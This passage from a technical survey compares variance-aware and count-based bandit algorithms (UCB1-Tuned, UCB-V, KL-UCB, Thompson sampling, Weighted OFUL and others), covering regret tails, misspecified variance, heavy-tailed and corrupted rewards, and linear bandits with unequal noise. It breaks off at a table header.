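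Those averages may be too favorable as well. In a two-armed test, Garivier and Cappé found that results from 1,000 runs or fewer were unreliable and typically overrated "risky" rules, UCB1-Tuned in particular. On average, UCB1-Tuned pulled the worse arm only slightly more often than KL-UCB did, but the number of pulls varied enough across runs to make them doubt that its worst cases stay under control. In Wolf's first problem, a learner that abandons the best arm early loses about 100,000. If UCB1-Tuned did this in one run out of 1,000, its expected regret would be about 130 instead of 31, and there would be a 90% chance that 100 runs included no such failure.

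### Measured variance or a smaller bonus

Wolf says UCB1 did poorly on the small gaps because it can't adapt to variance, and concludes that variance-aware rules do best when gaps are small and noise is high. The three problems are a weak test of this. The arms have variances of 0.094 and 0.090 in the second problem, which Wolf labels low-variance, and 0.098 and 0.094 in the third, which Wolf labels high-variance. The highest variance, 0.16, belongs to an arm in the first problem, which Wolf describes as low-variance in the discussion.

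A variance estimate also adds little when rewards are 0 or 1, because the mean determines the variance. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* notes that empirical KL-UCB is identical to ordinary KL-UCB in this case.

Most of UCB1-Tuned's advantage over UCB1 comes from its smaller bonus. The two arms' scores stay nearly equal, so late in the run their bonuses must differ by about the gap between their means. Solving this condition for the second problem predicts a regret of about 1,150 for UCB1, 350 for UCB-V and 216 for UCB1-Tuned, all within about 2% of Wolf's results. The same calculation gives about 360 for a version of UCB1-Tuned that assumes every arm has the maximum variance of 1/4 instead of measuring it.

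That version is a count-based rule, yet its regret is less than a third of UCB1's. Measuring the variance reduces regret by a further factor of only 1.7. In the first problem, the cap of 1/4 applies to the worse arm for almost the whole run, so that arm's measured variance does not affect its bonus. The eightfold advantage there is the ratio of the constants in the two formulas, 2 and 1/4.

UCB1-Tuned's smaller bonus risks higher regret. At its cap, the bonus equals that of a count-based learner that assumes a variance of 1/8. An arm that gives rewards of 0 and 1 with equal probability has twice that variance, and for Gaussian rewards, underestimating the variance makes regret grow as a power of T. The risk was lower in Wolf's problems than it would be with means near 0.5, because their best arms have variances of only about 0.09.

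PAC-UCB is a variance-aware rule, although Wolf lists it as not variance-aware and describes its confidence intervals as independent of the variance. Audibert and colleagues, who introduced it, define it as a form of UCB-V in which the exploration term depends on the arm's own number of pulls instead of the current round, and the bonus still contains the measured variance. PAC-UCB's regret in the three problems was 100, 396 and 417, close to UCB-V's.

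Wolf lists Efficient-UCBV as variance-aware, but it should not be classed that way because an arm's measured variance hardly changes its bonus. It also beat UCB1 every time, with regrets of 48, 461 and 476.

The eighth rule, UCB-Improved, works in phases and permanently drops arms that look inferior. Its regret was 32,500 in the first problem and about 2,500 in the others. Wolf attributes this regret to cautious bounds and prolonged exploration, but the averages and spread of the rewards are consistent with the rule dropping the best arm early in about a third of runs in the first problem and half of them in the others. Wolf had changed the rule to pull one arm per round. That change or the chosen settings may explain the failure, so these results are little evidence about the original rule.

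### Tests that include KL-UCB and Thompson sampling

Wolf did not test KL-UCB or Thompson sampling, which are both strong competitors when rewards are 0 or 1. *Thompson Sampling* (2012) compares them on two two-armed problems of 10,000 rounds, one with low and one with high mean rewards. Thompson sampling had lower regret than KL-UCB in both, and both rules did much better than ordinary UCB, even early on. A further test used ten arms, 20,000 rounds and 50,000 runs, enough to include failures that 100 runs would probably miss. Thompson sampling, which infers the variance from the average reward, had the lowest mean regret, while UCB-V, which measures the variance, was further from the Lai-Robbins lower bound.

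UCB-V can outperform KL-UCB when the variance of the rewards can't be inferred from their mean. *Adaptive Monte Carlo via Bandit Allocation* (2014) predicts that KL-UCB will do better than UCB-V except when sample sizes are large and variances are small. Mukherjee and colleagues cite an experiment by Garivier and Cappé with exponentially distributed rewards, in which UCB-V beat both KL-UCB and UCB1.

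Mukherjee and colleagues also ran four tests of their own rule, Efficient-UCBV, with 100 runs each:

- The first had 20 arms with rewards of 0 or 1, as in web advertising. Nineteen had a mean of 0.07 and one had a mean of 0.10, and the horizon was 60,000 rounds.
- The second had 100 Gaussian arms and 300,000 rounds. The best arm had a mean of 0.09 and a variance of 0.25, and its closest competitors had a mean of 0.07 and a variance of 0.01.
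- The third had 100 Gaussian arms and 400,000 rounds, with a best mean of 0.05 and all others at 0.04 or 0.045. Most arms, including the best, had variances of 0.2 or more.
- The fourth also had 100 Gaussian arms and 400,000 rounds. The best arm had a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.25. The others all had a mean of 0.09, with variances below 0.05 for about half of them and around 0.2 for the rest.

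Efficient-UCBV beat UCB-V in all four tests, and it beat Thompson sampling with Gaussian priors in the three tests that used Gaussian rewards. In the second test, UCB-V did much worse than Thompson sampling, so measuring the variance was not enough to do well there.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute their rule's success partly to its allocating pulls in proportion to the variance, but the variance hardly affects its bonus. The size of the bonus is the more likely cause, as in Wolf's problems. In the fourth test, the square of the bonus after n pulls is at most about 4.7/n, whereas UCB1's reaches 26/n. The rule's guarantee also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but the rewards here are Gaussian and fall outside that range. About 42% of the best arm's rewards in the fourth test are negative.

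In Wolf's results on the two small gaps, Efficient-UCBV had about 30% higher regret than UCB-V, which contradicts the claim that it is generally better. One reason is that its bonus depends on the number of arms. The logarithmic factor starts at 2 ln(T/K), so the learner explores more with two arms than with 100. Efficient-UCBV therefore has an advantage on problems with many arms.

*Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) reports that, in a large set of simulations, the number of arms and the reward variance were the only features of a problem that affected how algorithms ranked. It also criticizes the most extensive earlier comparison, by Vermorel and Mohri (2005), for not fully tuning its algorithms, which may have made some of them look worse than they are. The same objection applies to tests that compare a new rule with an aggressive bonus to UCB1 or UCB-V at cautious default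 settings. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute their algorithm's win over UCB-V to its exploration parameters.

### Tuning from a small dataset

Because a designer usually cannot test several settings on the real problem, she may test them in a simulator fitted to a small existing dataset. Guo and colleagues compare two ways to do this. In plug-in selection, she fits one simulator and deploys the setting that performs best in it. In uncertainty-aware selection, she fits many simulators, each to a resampled or simulated version of the data, and deploys the setting with the best average performance across them.

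They apply both methods to their count-based versions of UCB and Thompson sampling, in which the designer chooses the assumed reward variance θ. This choice is the only step that takes uncertainty about the variance into account.

The test problem again has two Gaussian arms with a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and the dataset contains 25 trials. The estimated gap from 25 trials split between two arms has a standard error of about 1.2, which is larger than the gap itself. If the data show a large gap or little noise by chance, the problem looks easy in the fitted simulator and a small θ looks best.

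Over 5,000 rounds of the real problem, UCB's regret was about 580 when θ was a tenth of the true variance, 140 at three tenths and 80 at six tenths. Guo and colleagues repeated the measurement for sixteen combinations of gap and noise. In all of them, halving the best θ added between 1.1 and 4.7 times as much regret as doubling it.

Averaging over many simulators lowered the mean regret for both algorithms. It also reduced the variance of regret, by about half for UCB and more than half for Thompson sampling:

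| Algorithm | Variance with plug-in selection | Variance with uncertainty-aware selection |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1,137 | 573 |
| Thompson sampling | 869 | 363 |

These figures correspond to standard deviations of 34 and 24 for UCB, and 29 and 19 for Thompson sampling. They measure how much the expected regret of the chosen setting changes from one 25-trial dataset to another. They exclude the learner's run-to-run variability after deployment, so they are not comparable with the reward variances in Wolf's study.

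The improvement came mainly from avoiding settings that explore too little. Such settings accounted for 61% of the regret under plug-in selection and 51% under uncertainty-aware selection. Guo and colleagues also prove that, as the horizon T grows, uncertainty-aware selection never leads to less exploration than plug-in selection. With a large dataset, the probability is at least about 1/4 that regret grows as a power of T under plug-in selection but only logarithmically under uncertainty-aware selection.

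The 1/4 has a simple explanation. Over a long horizon, the best θ for a single simulator is close to the measured variance of the arm that looks best, which is too low about half the time. With many simulators, the other arm is best in some of them, so θ must cover the larger of the two measured variances. If the arms are equally noisy, the probability that the measured variance is too low for the arm that looks best and too high for the other is about 1/4. With a large dataset, however, both measurements are nearly correct, so the power of T is close to zero and the difference appears only over extremely long horizons.

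Guo and colleagues also tested the method on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. The designer chooses the reward weights used to train a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the simulators differ in the robot's mass, friction and joint damping. With datasets of 20, 80 and 320 episodes for each robot, uncertainty-aware selection had the higher mean success score in all six cases, by 0.005 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was statistically significant in three of them.

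The largest gain was in the worse outcomes. For Hopper with 20 episodes, the mean rose from 0.933 to 0.956, while the 10th percentile rose from 0.764 to 0.930. A more pessimistic version scored each setting by its 10th percentile across the simulators instead of its average, but this did not help. For Walker2d with 20 episodes, the pessimistic version had a mean score of 0.558, compared with 0.585 for plug-in selection.

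## Rare large losses and wrong assumptions

In one of Wolf's simulations, about two disastrous runs in 100 probably accounted for most of explore-then-commit's average regret. UCB rules and Thompson sampling keep exploring, so they eventually return to an arm they have underrated. But the run can end before they do, and tuning a rule for the lowest possible expected regret leaves little protection against such long delays. A wrong assumption about the noise makes them far more common.

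### An unlucky start

Audibert and colleagues found that the distribution of UCB-V's regret can have two peaks. Most runs end with regret of order ln T, but a few end near ΔT, the loss from pulling an inferior arm in almost every round. The proportion of runs in the second peak shrinks only as a power of T. They add that the same holds for UCB1.

Suppose the best arm gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and the other arm always gives 0.8. A UCB-V learner uses the less cautious parameters from the earlier section, ζ = 1 and c = 1/6. If the best arm's first m rewards are all 0, its average and measured variance are zero, so its score is only the range term, ln t / (2m). The learner returns to the best arm when this term exceeds about 0.8, near round e^(1.6m).

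| Zeros at the start | Probability | Round of return | Regret by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 135 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 630 | 63 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 1,500 |

Each further zero is ten times less likely but makes the wait only about five times longer. The probability of losing more than z therefore falls as a power of z, roughly z^(−1.44), rather than exponentially. In a run of 10,000 rounds, a learner that gets six zeros never returns, whether or not more zeros would have followed. All these runs end with regret near 1,000, which produces the second peak.

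With the more cautious c = 1, it would take 35 zeros in a row to keep the learner away for 10,000 rounds. For c = 1 and ζ above 1, Audibert and colleagues prove that the probability that regret exceeds z is at most of order z^(−ζ), apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power. Raising ζ makes runs with large regret rarer but increases regret in ordinary runs.

If the best arm's lowest possible reward is above the second-best arm's mean, its early rewards cannot be misleadingly low, and large regret becomes exponentially unlikely. If its reward is sometimes below that mean, the probability of large regret shrinks only polynomially.

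Knowing the horizon T also helps. If the learner in the example used ln T in place of ln t, with T = 10,000, it would abandon the best arm only after the sixth zero, and the losses of 14, 63 and 300 would disappear. Audibert and colleagues show that a bonus based on 3 ln T keeps regret within a fixed multiple of ln T except with probability of order 1/T. For a bonus based on 3 ln t, they can guarantee only that the failure probability falls as a power of ln T. They conjectured that no rule could match the first guarantee without knowing T. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) reports that Salomon and Audibert later proved an impossibility result of this kind.

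### The tail of optimized rules

A rule is optimized for a family of reward distributions if its expected regret reaches the Lai-Robbins lower bound on every problem in that family. KL-UCB and Thompson sampling are examples. Fan and Glynn prove that for Gaussian arms with known variance, and for most other continuous one-parameter families, every optimized rule satisfies

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for x between any small power of T and a constant multiple of T. The symbol ≈ means that the two sides have the same power of x, so constants and logarithmic factors can differ. The Cauchy distribution has the same 1/x tail, but here the horizon cuts it off.

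The proof compares the real problem with one in which the best arm's mean is some value z below the second arm's mean μ₂. In that altered problem, an optimized learner pulls the arm only about ln T / KL(z, μ₂) times. The real arm, with mean μ₁, can produce equally bad rewards by chance, with probability roughly e^(−KL(z, μ₁)) per pull. Over that many pulls the probability is

T^(−KL(z, μ₁)/KL(z, μ₂)).

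For Gaussian arms, the exponent is −(μ₁ − z)²/(μ₂ − z)². With a gap of 0.1, it is −4 if z is 0.1 below μ₂, −1.21 if z is 1 below, and close to −1 if z is far below. A huge loss is therefore most likely to come from a few extremely low rewards from the best arm. Overrating the inferior arm for the whole run would require about T unusually high rewards, which is exponentially unlikely. Fan and Glynn also prove that the inferior arms' averages stay close to their true means even in runs with large regret.

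If the probability that regret exceeds x falls as 1/x, the tail is just light enough for expected regret to stay logarithmic. Losses between 10 and 100 contribute as much to the expectation as losses between 100 and 1,000, and the number of such tenfold ranges grows as ln T. But for any p above 1, the expected pth power of regret grows at least roughly as T^(p−1), so the standard deviation of regret eventually grows at nearly √T.

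Typical runs do not reveal the rare large losses that determine the variance of regret. For two Gaussian arms with unit variance and a gap of 1, an earlier limit theorem by Fan and Glynn describes typical regret as a normal distribution centered on 2 ln T with variance 8 ln T. At T = 10,000, the center is about 18 and the standard deviation is about 8.6. A histogram of a few hundred runs could match this distribution well and contain none of the rare large losses.

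The regret tail is lighter when rewards are 0 or 1, because the worst start is a string of zeros. For means μ₁ > μ₂, the exponent of x under KL-UCB is −ln(1 − μ₁)/ln(1 − μ₂). It is −1.43 for means of 0.9 and 0.8, but −1.02 for 0.9 and 0.895, so the tail is close to 1/x when the gap is small. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to rules optimized for either of two classes, all rewards in a known range and rewards with a known bound on a moment. It shows that neither class meets the condition that would impose a 1/x tail on every problem.

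Estimating the variance does not remove the 1/x tail either. The general form of the lower bound also covers rules optimized for Gaussian arms with unknown means and variances, and its exponent is again −1. The most likely bad start is now a few low rewards that happen to be almost identical, which give a low estimated mean and a tiny estimated variance. The same coincidence makes Thompson sampling with the Jeffreys prior fail.

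### A variance set too low

Fan and Glynn next consider a KL-UCB learner that assumes Gaussian rewards with variance σ² when the true variance is σ₀². With two arms, the tail exponent changes from −1 to −σ²/σ₀² for both KL-UCB and Thompson sampling. When σ² is too small, this matches the T^(1−σ²/σ₀²) growth in expected regret that Guo and colleagues found.

The table uses a true standard deviation of 0.5, a gap of Δ = 0.1 between the arms' means, T = 10,000 rounds and a bonus of σ√(2 ln t / n). It compares typical regret, (2σ²/Δ) ln T, with the chance that the best arm's first reward is so low that the learner never picks that arm again during the run. This happens when the reward falls more than σ√(2 ln T) below the other arm's mean, assuming the learner's average for the other arm is accurate.

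| Assumed standard deviation | Typical regret | Tail exponent | Chance of lock-out from the first reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 46 | −1 | 1 in 280,000 |
| 0.4 | 29 | −0.64 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 0.25 | 12 | −0.25 | 1 in 100 |

The wrong settings look better in a typical run because they waste fewer pulls. At 10,000 rounds, lock-outs from the first reward add only about 10 to expected regret, even in the last row. At a million rounds, their probability is still 0.23% and each one adds 100,000 to regret, so they raise expected regret by about 234. The correctly set learner's typical regret at that horizon is 69. The lock-out figures leave out lock-outs that begin after two or more poor rewards, so they understate how much lock-outs add to expected regret.

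As Fan and Glynn stress, even a slight error in the assumed variance prevents logarithmic regret in the limit, but small errors can take a very long time to matter. If the assumed variance is 10% too low, the growth factor is T^0.1, which overtakes ln T only after about 3 × 10¹⁵ rounds, ignoring constants.

Correlated rewards can increase regret in a similar way even when the learner has the right variance. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, each reward from an arm carries over a fraction β of the previous reward's deviation from the mean. The learner knows the exact variance of a single reward but assumes that rewards are independent. When both arms have the same β and noise, the tail exponent is at least −(1 − β)/(1 + β). With β = 0.5, this is −1/3, and expected regret grows at least roughly as T^(2/3), because an average of n such rewards is as uncertain as an average of n/3 independent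 ones. A variance-aware learner would be misled in the same way, because the variance of individual rewards does not measure the correlation between them.

The effect also appears with 0-1 rewards. When the best arm has a mean of 0.8 and the gap is 0.1, the exponent is −1.34 if rewards are independent. If the best arm instead succeeds 85% of the time after a success but only 60% after a failure, its mean is still 0.8, but the exponent becomes −0.76. In both examples, an arm's reward process advances only when the learner pulls that arm.

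### The price of a lighter tail

A learner can lower the risk of large losses by exploring more. Fan and Glynn multiply the exploration term in KL-UCB by 1 + b, which lowers the tail exponent to −(1 + b) or below. In the long run, expected regret is 1 + b times the Lai-Robbins lower bound. They also prove that any rule that guarantees this exponent on every problem in the family must have at least this much long-run expected regret.

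For Gaussian rewards, the change is equivalent to assuming a variance 1 + b times as large, so it also protects against underestimating the noise. With b = 1, typical regret in the example doubles from 46 to 92, but the tail of the regret distribution falls as 1/x² instead of 1/x. Expected regret also stays logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most twice the assumed value.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues ask what it would take to make large losses exponentially unlikely. They allow regret to grow as T^α in the worst case and as T^β on any fixed problem, up to logarithmic factors, with α between 1/2 and 1 and β at most α. On a fixed problem, the smallest achievable probability of regret above x is then, again up to constants and logarithms in the exponent:

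- e^(−T^β) if the learner knows the horizon
- e^(−x^β) if it does not.

A rule with logarithmic regret has β = 0, so it can't have an exponential tail. With β = 1/2 and T = 10,000, T^β is 100 while ln T is about 9. Regret in ordinary runs may therefore be about ten times higher, while the probability of catastrophic loss may fall from the scale of 1/10,000 to the scale of e^(−100). The hidden constants could change both figures considerably.

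Their rule for a known horizon drops an arm when its upper confidence bound falls below another arm's lower bound. The bonus is

min{ η₁(T/K)^α √(ln T) / n, η₂ √(T^β ln T / n) },

where η₁ and η₂ are tuning constants. The second expression applies first. It is wider than a standard bonus by a factor of T^(β/2), which makes it very unlikely that the learner drops the best arm after a bad start. The first expression takes over after many pulls and shrinks as 1/n, so the learner does not spend too long comparing nearly equal arms. The rule is count-based and does not need to know the noise level. When β is positive, a poor guess at the variance changes the constants but not the growth rate of regret.

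Forced exploration is another way to make large losses less likely. g-Forcing, a mean-only rule with an exploration schedule, pulls the least-sampled arm whenever some arm has fewer than g(t) pulls, and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average. Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026), in *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, study this rule and a version, EL-F, that replaces the average with an upper bound. The bound is the highest mean the learner can get by reweighting the observed rewards without making the weights too implausible. It therefore adapts to the scatter of the rewards, and neither version needs to know their range or variance.

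If rewards have light tails and g grows faster than ln t, even slightly, expected regret is at most g(T) times the sum of the gaps, plus a constant. The probability of regret beyond the forced exploration falls faster than any power. For two Gaussian arms with the same variance and a slowly growing g, the probability of regret proportional to T is about

e^(−(Δ²/(2σ²)) · g(T)),

and no rule with the same limit on expected regret can improve on this exponent.

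At realistic horizons, this guarantee can be very weak. With Δ = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and g(t) = (ln t)^1.5, the learner forces only about 28 pulls of each arm in 10,000 rounds, and the formula gives a probability of 0.57. This probability doesn't fall below 1/T until ln T exceeds 2,500. A larger g would help, but the right size again depends on the gap and the noise. Gupta and colleagues prove that EL-F never has higher regret than g-Forcing on the same reward sequences in two-armed problems where the inferior arm always gives the same reward. In their experiments on harder problems, EL-F reduced long stretches of pulling the wrong arm.

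### Unstable pull counts

UCB-V can also behave unpredictably in problems where no single run is disastrous. Han and Xu studied how often it pulls each of two arms with rewards between 0 and 1, and the later version by Fan and colleagues retains their finding that these counts can be unstable. The instability arises in the unfavorable case described earlier, with a nearly noiseless best arm and a gap close to σ₂√(C/T). As before, σ₂ is the noisy arm's standard deviation and C is ρ ln T, where ρ sets the amount of exploration. The outcome depends on the ratio

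Λ = σ₂√(C/T) / Δ.

The numerator is the bonus the noisy arm would have after T pulls, the smallest it can reach within the run.

- If Λ is below 1, the noisy arm's bonus falls below the gap before the end, and the learner then turns to the best arm, which gets a share of the rounds of at least about 1 − Λ².
- If Λ is above 1, the noisy arm's bonus exceeds the gap throughout. The best arm gets only about √(CT)/(σ₂(1 − 1/Λ)) pulls, a vanishing share of T.
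- If Λ is at 1, the best arm's pull count can be of either order, depending on the run.

For T = 1,000,000, ρ = 2, σ₂ = 0.5 and a best arm with no noise, Λ equals 1 at a gap of about 0.0026. Solving Han and Xu's equation for the pull counts gives the best arm 75% of the rounds at Λ = 0.5, 14% at Λ = 1 and 2% at Λ = 2. The 14% figure is an unreliable prediction because, even after nearly a million pulls, the noisy arm's average has a standard error of 0.0005, about 19% of the gap. The best arm's share falls to about 5% if that average is one standard error too high and rises to about 33% if it is one standard error too low.

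Han and Xu prove that this spread persists as T grows. In their example, the best arm always gives the same reward and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the critical gap, the best arm has a fixed positive chance of getting at most about √T ln T pulls, and also a fixed positive chance of getting at least about T/√(ln T). This happens even if the learner knows both variances exactly, so errors in the variance estimates are not the cause.

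Unstable counts affect later analysis of the data, such as computing a confidence interval for a treatment's effect. The usual 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96S/√n, assumes that the rewards did not influence n. An adaptive learner always violates this assumption, but the interval remains valid for long runs if n settles close to a predictable number. At Λ = 1, n does not settle this way. The learner pulls the noisy arm less after low rewards and more after high ones, so the error in the average is linked to the number of pulls, and the standardized error need not follow a normal distribution. In Han and Xu's simulation with 50,000 rounds and 2,000 runs, the standardized error was visibly biased under UCB-V at Λ = 1, but close to normal under a count-based UCB rule.

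UCB1 avoids the problem because its bonuses don't depend on variance. As the gap shrinks, each arm's share of pulls approaches one half, and the best arm's share never vanishes. Han and Xu cite proofs by Kalvit and Zeevi and by Khamaru and Zhang that count-based UCB has predictable pull counts at every gap. UCB-V is also stable when both arms have substantial noise, or when Λ stays away from 1. Even then, the counts approach their predicted values slowly, so an interval based on them can be inaccurate at moderate horizons.

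### Heavy-tailed rewards

The regret tails above can arise even when rewards have light tails. In some applications, such as investment or online advertising, the rewards themselves have heavy tails, and rare extreme values determine much of the mean.

A sample variance can be badly misleading when large payments are rare. Suppose an arm pays 1 in most rounds but 1,001 with probability 0.001, so its mean is 2 and its variance is about 999. After 100 pulls, about 90% of learners have seen no large payment, so they have an average of 1 and a measured variance of 0. Without a range term, they would treat the arm as poor and certain. A learner that has seen one large payment has an average of 11 and a measured variance of 9,900, about ten times too high. The range term in UCB-V would allow for these errors if the designer set b to 1,001, but many heavy-tailed distributions have no upper limit.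 Some have infinite variance, in which case the measured variance does not converge.

The plain average is also unreliable. If the learner knows only the rewards' variance σ², the average of n rewards needs an error margin of about σ/√(nδ) for a guarantee that fails with probability δ. With δ = 1/10,000, the margin is 100σ/√n, compared with 4.3σ/√n for Gaussian rewards. Using the wider margin as an exploration bonus would require far too many pulls.

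One remedy is a truncated mean, which replaces every reward larger in size than a threshold B with zero before averaging. Suppose the learner knows that the expected value of |X|^(1+ε) is at most u, for some ε between 0 and 1. Truncation then shifts the mean by at most u/B^ε, and the remaining rewards are bounded, so a Bernstein inequality applies to them. Writing L for ln(1/δ), the choice B = (un/L)^(1/(1+ε)) balances the two errors and gives a total of order

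u^(1/(1+ε)) · (L/n)^(ε/(1+ε)).

For ε = 1, this is √(uL/n), the same rate as for Gaussian rewards. The truncation threshold rises with n, so the bias vanishes as data accumulate. In the example with rare large payments, u is about 1,003. After 100 pulls the truncated mean is still close to 1, but with L = 9.2 the error margin is about 10, so the learner keeps exploring. The margin is this wide because it depends on the assumed moment bound u rather than on the spread of the observed rewards.

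Catoni's estimator reduces the influence of extreme rewards without discarding them. It chooses the value m for which the sum of ψ(a(X − m)) over all rewards is zero, where a is a scale set from n, L and a bound on the variance. The function ψ is nearly linear close to zero but grows only logarithmically for large deviations. One example is ψ(y) = ln(1 + y + y²/2) for positive y, with ψ(−y) = −ψ(y), which counts a scaled deviation of 100 as about 8.5. With a suitable variance bound, the error is close to the Gaussian σ√(2L/n). Unlike truncation toward zero, the method does not depend on where zero lies on the reward scale, but it requires a finite variance.

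Heavy tails can cause large regret even with a good estimator. *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) gives an algorithm for ordinary bandits whose regret is of order (σ/Δ)^(1/(p−1)) · ln T for each suboptimal arm, where p = 1 + ε is the order of the bounded moment and σ is now the bound on that moment. Ignoring constants, with σ = 1, Δ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, this is 92 for p = 2 and 920 for p = 1.5, compared with a regret of 1,000 from always pulling the inferior arm.

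Such bounds assume that the learner knows a moment bound. Without any restriction on the rewards, logarithmic regret is impossible, because an arm with a poor record might still occasionally give an enormous reward. In *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, Genalti and Metelli (2026) prove that any learner that does not know the bound u faces a trade-off between its regret on fixed problems and its worst-case regret. Their algorithm, which explores on a schedule, matches the best trade-off up to logarithmic factors. Its regret is sublinear for every fixed ε, but no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret uniformly over all ε between 0 and 1.

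Not knowing the range of bounded rewards can similarly increase regret. Gupta and colleagues cite a result by Hadiji and Stoltz that, in this setting, a learner with worst-case regret of order √T must have regret of at least order √T on fixed problems. At 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and ln T is about 9, ignoring constant factors.

### Corrupted rewards

A faulty sensor, a fraudulent user or an opponent may also change the rewards that the learner observes. Removing extreme values does not solve this problem, because a false reward can fall within the normal range. In the example from the start of this section, someone can change the best arm's first six rewards to 0, a total change of at most 6, and stop the UCB-V learner from returning to that arm until about round 15,000. The learner loses 1,500 in reward as a result. Because the six zeros have no variance, they also narrow the learner's confidence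 interval around the false average.

*Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits* reports regret of order ln T + C^(1/p) for its algorithm, where C is now a limit on total corruption rather than a measure of exploration. For p = 2 and C = 100, the extra term is 10 before constants. If an opponent controls the rewards throughout, the same algorithm has worst-case regret of order K^(1−1/p) · T^(1/p), which is √(KT) for p = 2. The best earlier bound of this kind that made no additional assumption about the rewards was larger by a factor of ln K · (ln T)⁴. At T = 10,000, (ln T)⁴ is about 7,200, so the earlier bound was too loose to be useful at that horizon.

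## Linear and contextual bandits with unequal noise

In a linear bandit, each action has a mean reward aᵀθ, where a is the action's vector of d known features and θ is an unknown vector shared by all actions. In a contextual problem, the features can change from round to round. Because θ is shared, a misleading reward from one action can distort the estimates for all of them, whereas with separate arms it affects only the estimate for the arm that produced it.

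The amount of noise can depend on the action or on the round. A headline that 2% of readers click has a reward variance of about 0.02, while one that half of them click has a variance of 0.25. A sensor may be accurate on some days and inaccurate on others. Statisticians call unequal noise heteroscedastic. In this section, σₜ² is the noise variance in round t, and Λ is the sum of these variances over all T rounds, not the ratio Λ used earlier for UCB-V.

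### Weighted least squares

Ordinary least squares picks the θ with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors, so every observation counts equally. Weighted least squares divides each squared error by that observation's variance and minimizes

Σ (rₜ − aₜᵀθ)² / σₜ².

Suppose two measurements of the same quantity give 2.0 and 0.5, with variances of 1 and 0.01. Their inverse-variance weights are 1 and 100, so the weighted estimate is (2.0 + 100 × 0.5)/101, or about 0.515, with a variance of 1/101. The plain average is 1.25, and its variance of about 0.25 is roughly 25 times as large. Even using the second measurement alone, with its variance of 0.01, would be better than averaging the two equally.

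Weighting does harm if the stated variances are wrong. If the second measurement actually has a variance of 1, like the first, the weighted estimate has a true variance of 0.98, but the learner calculates 0.0099 and so understates the standard error by a factor of ten.

With several features, the learner can also combine observations of different actions. Suppose it has tried the action (1, 0) 100 times with variance 1, and the action (1, 1) once with variance 0.01. Its estimate of each mean has a variance of 0.01. Subtracting the first estimate from the second gives an estimate of the mean of (0, 1), which the learner has never tried, with a variance of 0.02.

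In general, the learner keeps a matrix A = λI + Σ aₜaₜᵀ/σₜ², where the small constant λ makes A invertible before there is much data. The uncertainty about an action's mean is

w(a) = √(aᵀA⁻¹a).

With a single feature that always equals 1 and constant noise, this is the familiar σ/√n, apart from the effect of λ.

### From weights to choices

OFUL, which Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues introduced in 2011, is the linear counterpart of a count-based rule. It records which actions the learner has tried but assumes the same noise level throughout. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020) extends it to Weighted OFUL, a variance-aware rule. In each round, the learner does the following:

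1. It chooses the available action with the highest aᵀθ̂ + βw(a), where θ̂ is the current estimate.
2. It observes the reward and obtains the variance of the noise, or an upper bound on it.
3. It weights the observation by the inverse of that variance, subject to a cap on the weight.
4. It updates θ̂ and the confidence region, an ellipsoid around θ̂ that contains the true θ with high probability.

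The score in step 1 is the action's highest mean reward under any θ in the ellipsoid. The radius β grows roughly as √d. In Weighted OFUL, the environment supplies the variance in step 2. The learner has to estimate it only in the many-step version of the method.

The variances enter the regret as follows. If the ellipsoid contains θ, the loss in round t is at most 2βw(aₜ). The ratio w(aₜ)²/σₜ² measures how much the learner learns from the reward, and these ratios sum to at most order d ln T because each informative reward shrinks the ellipsoid. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of the w(aₜ) is then at most of order √Λ · √(d ln T). Multiplying by β gives a regret of order d√Λ, up to logarithmic factors.

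Step 3 caps the weights because a small variance does not rule out a large error. For example, noise that is zero in 9,999 rounds out of 10,000 and ±1 in the other has a variance of only 0.0001, so without a cap the one noisy observation would get a weight of 10,000. If R is the largest possible size of the noise, Weighted OFUL treats every variance as at least R²/d. This raises Λ by up to TR²/d and so adds a second term, R√(dT), to the regret bound. The term plays the same role as the range term in UCB-V, but it grows with the horizon even when there is no noise.

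### Known and unknown variances

*Computationally Efficient Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhou and Gu, 2022) removed the √(dT) term. Its rule, Weighted OFUL+, replaces the fixed cap with one that depends on the action. An observation gets a large weight only if its variance is small and the learner already knows the action's mean fairly well. A rare large error then has little effect, because earlier data already make the estimate precise in that direction. As the learner explores, the cap loosens and low-noise rounds count almost fully. Zhou and Gu note that an earlier method used a similar cap, without the variances, to protect linear bandits against corrupted rewards.

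Weighted OFUL+ still requires the variance of each round as an input. If the variance depends only on the action, the learner could estimate it from repeated trials, but if it changes freely from round to round, a single reward gives almost no information about it. Two earlier methods, VOFUL and VOFUL2, don't require the variances. They define the confidence region by a separate test for each possible direction of the action vector, and the number of tests grows exponentially with d.

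*Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) solved the problem with SAVE, an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. SAVE sorts past observations into layers by how uncertain the learner was about the action. Within a layer, it weights observations so that they all carry the same uncertainty and sets the confidence radius from the squared prediction errors so far. The learner therefore needs only the total noise over many rounds, which it can estimate, and not the noise of any single round.

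The table gives the bounds without constants or logarithms, taking R as 1. The example has 10 features, 10,000 rounds and a noise standard deviation of 0.1 in every round, so Λ is 100.

| Rule | Regret bound | Example | Needs each round's variance | Practical to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
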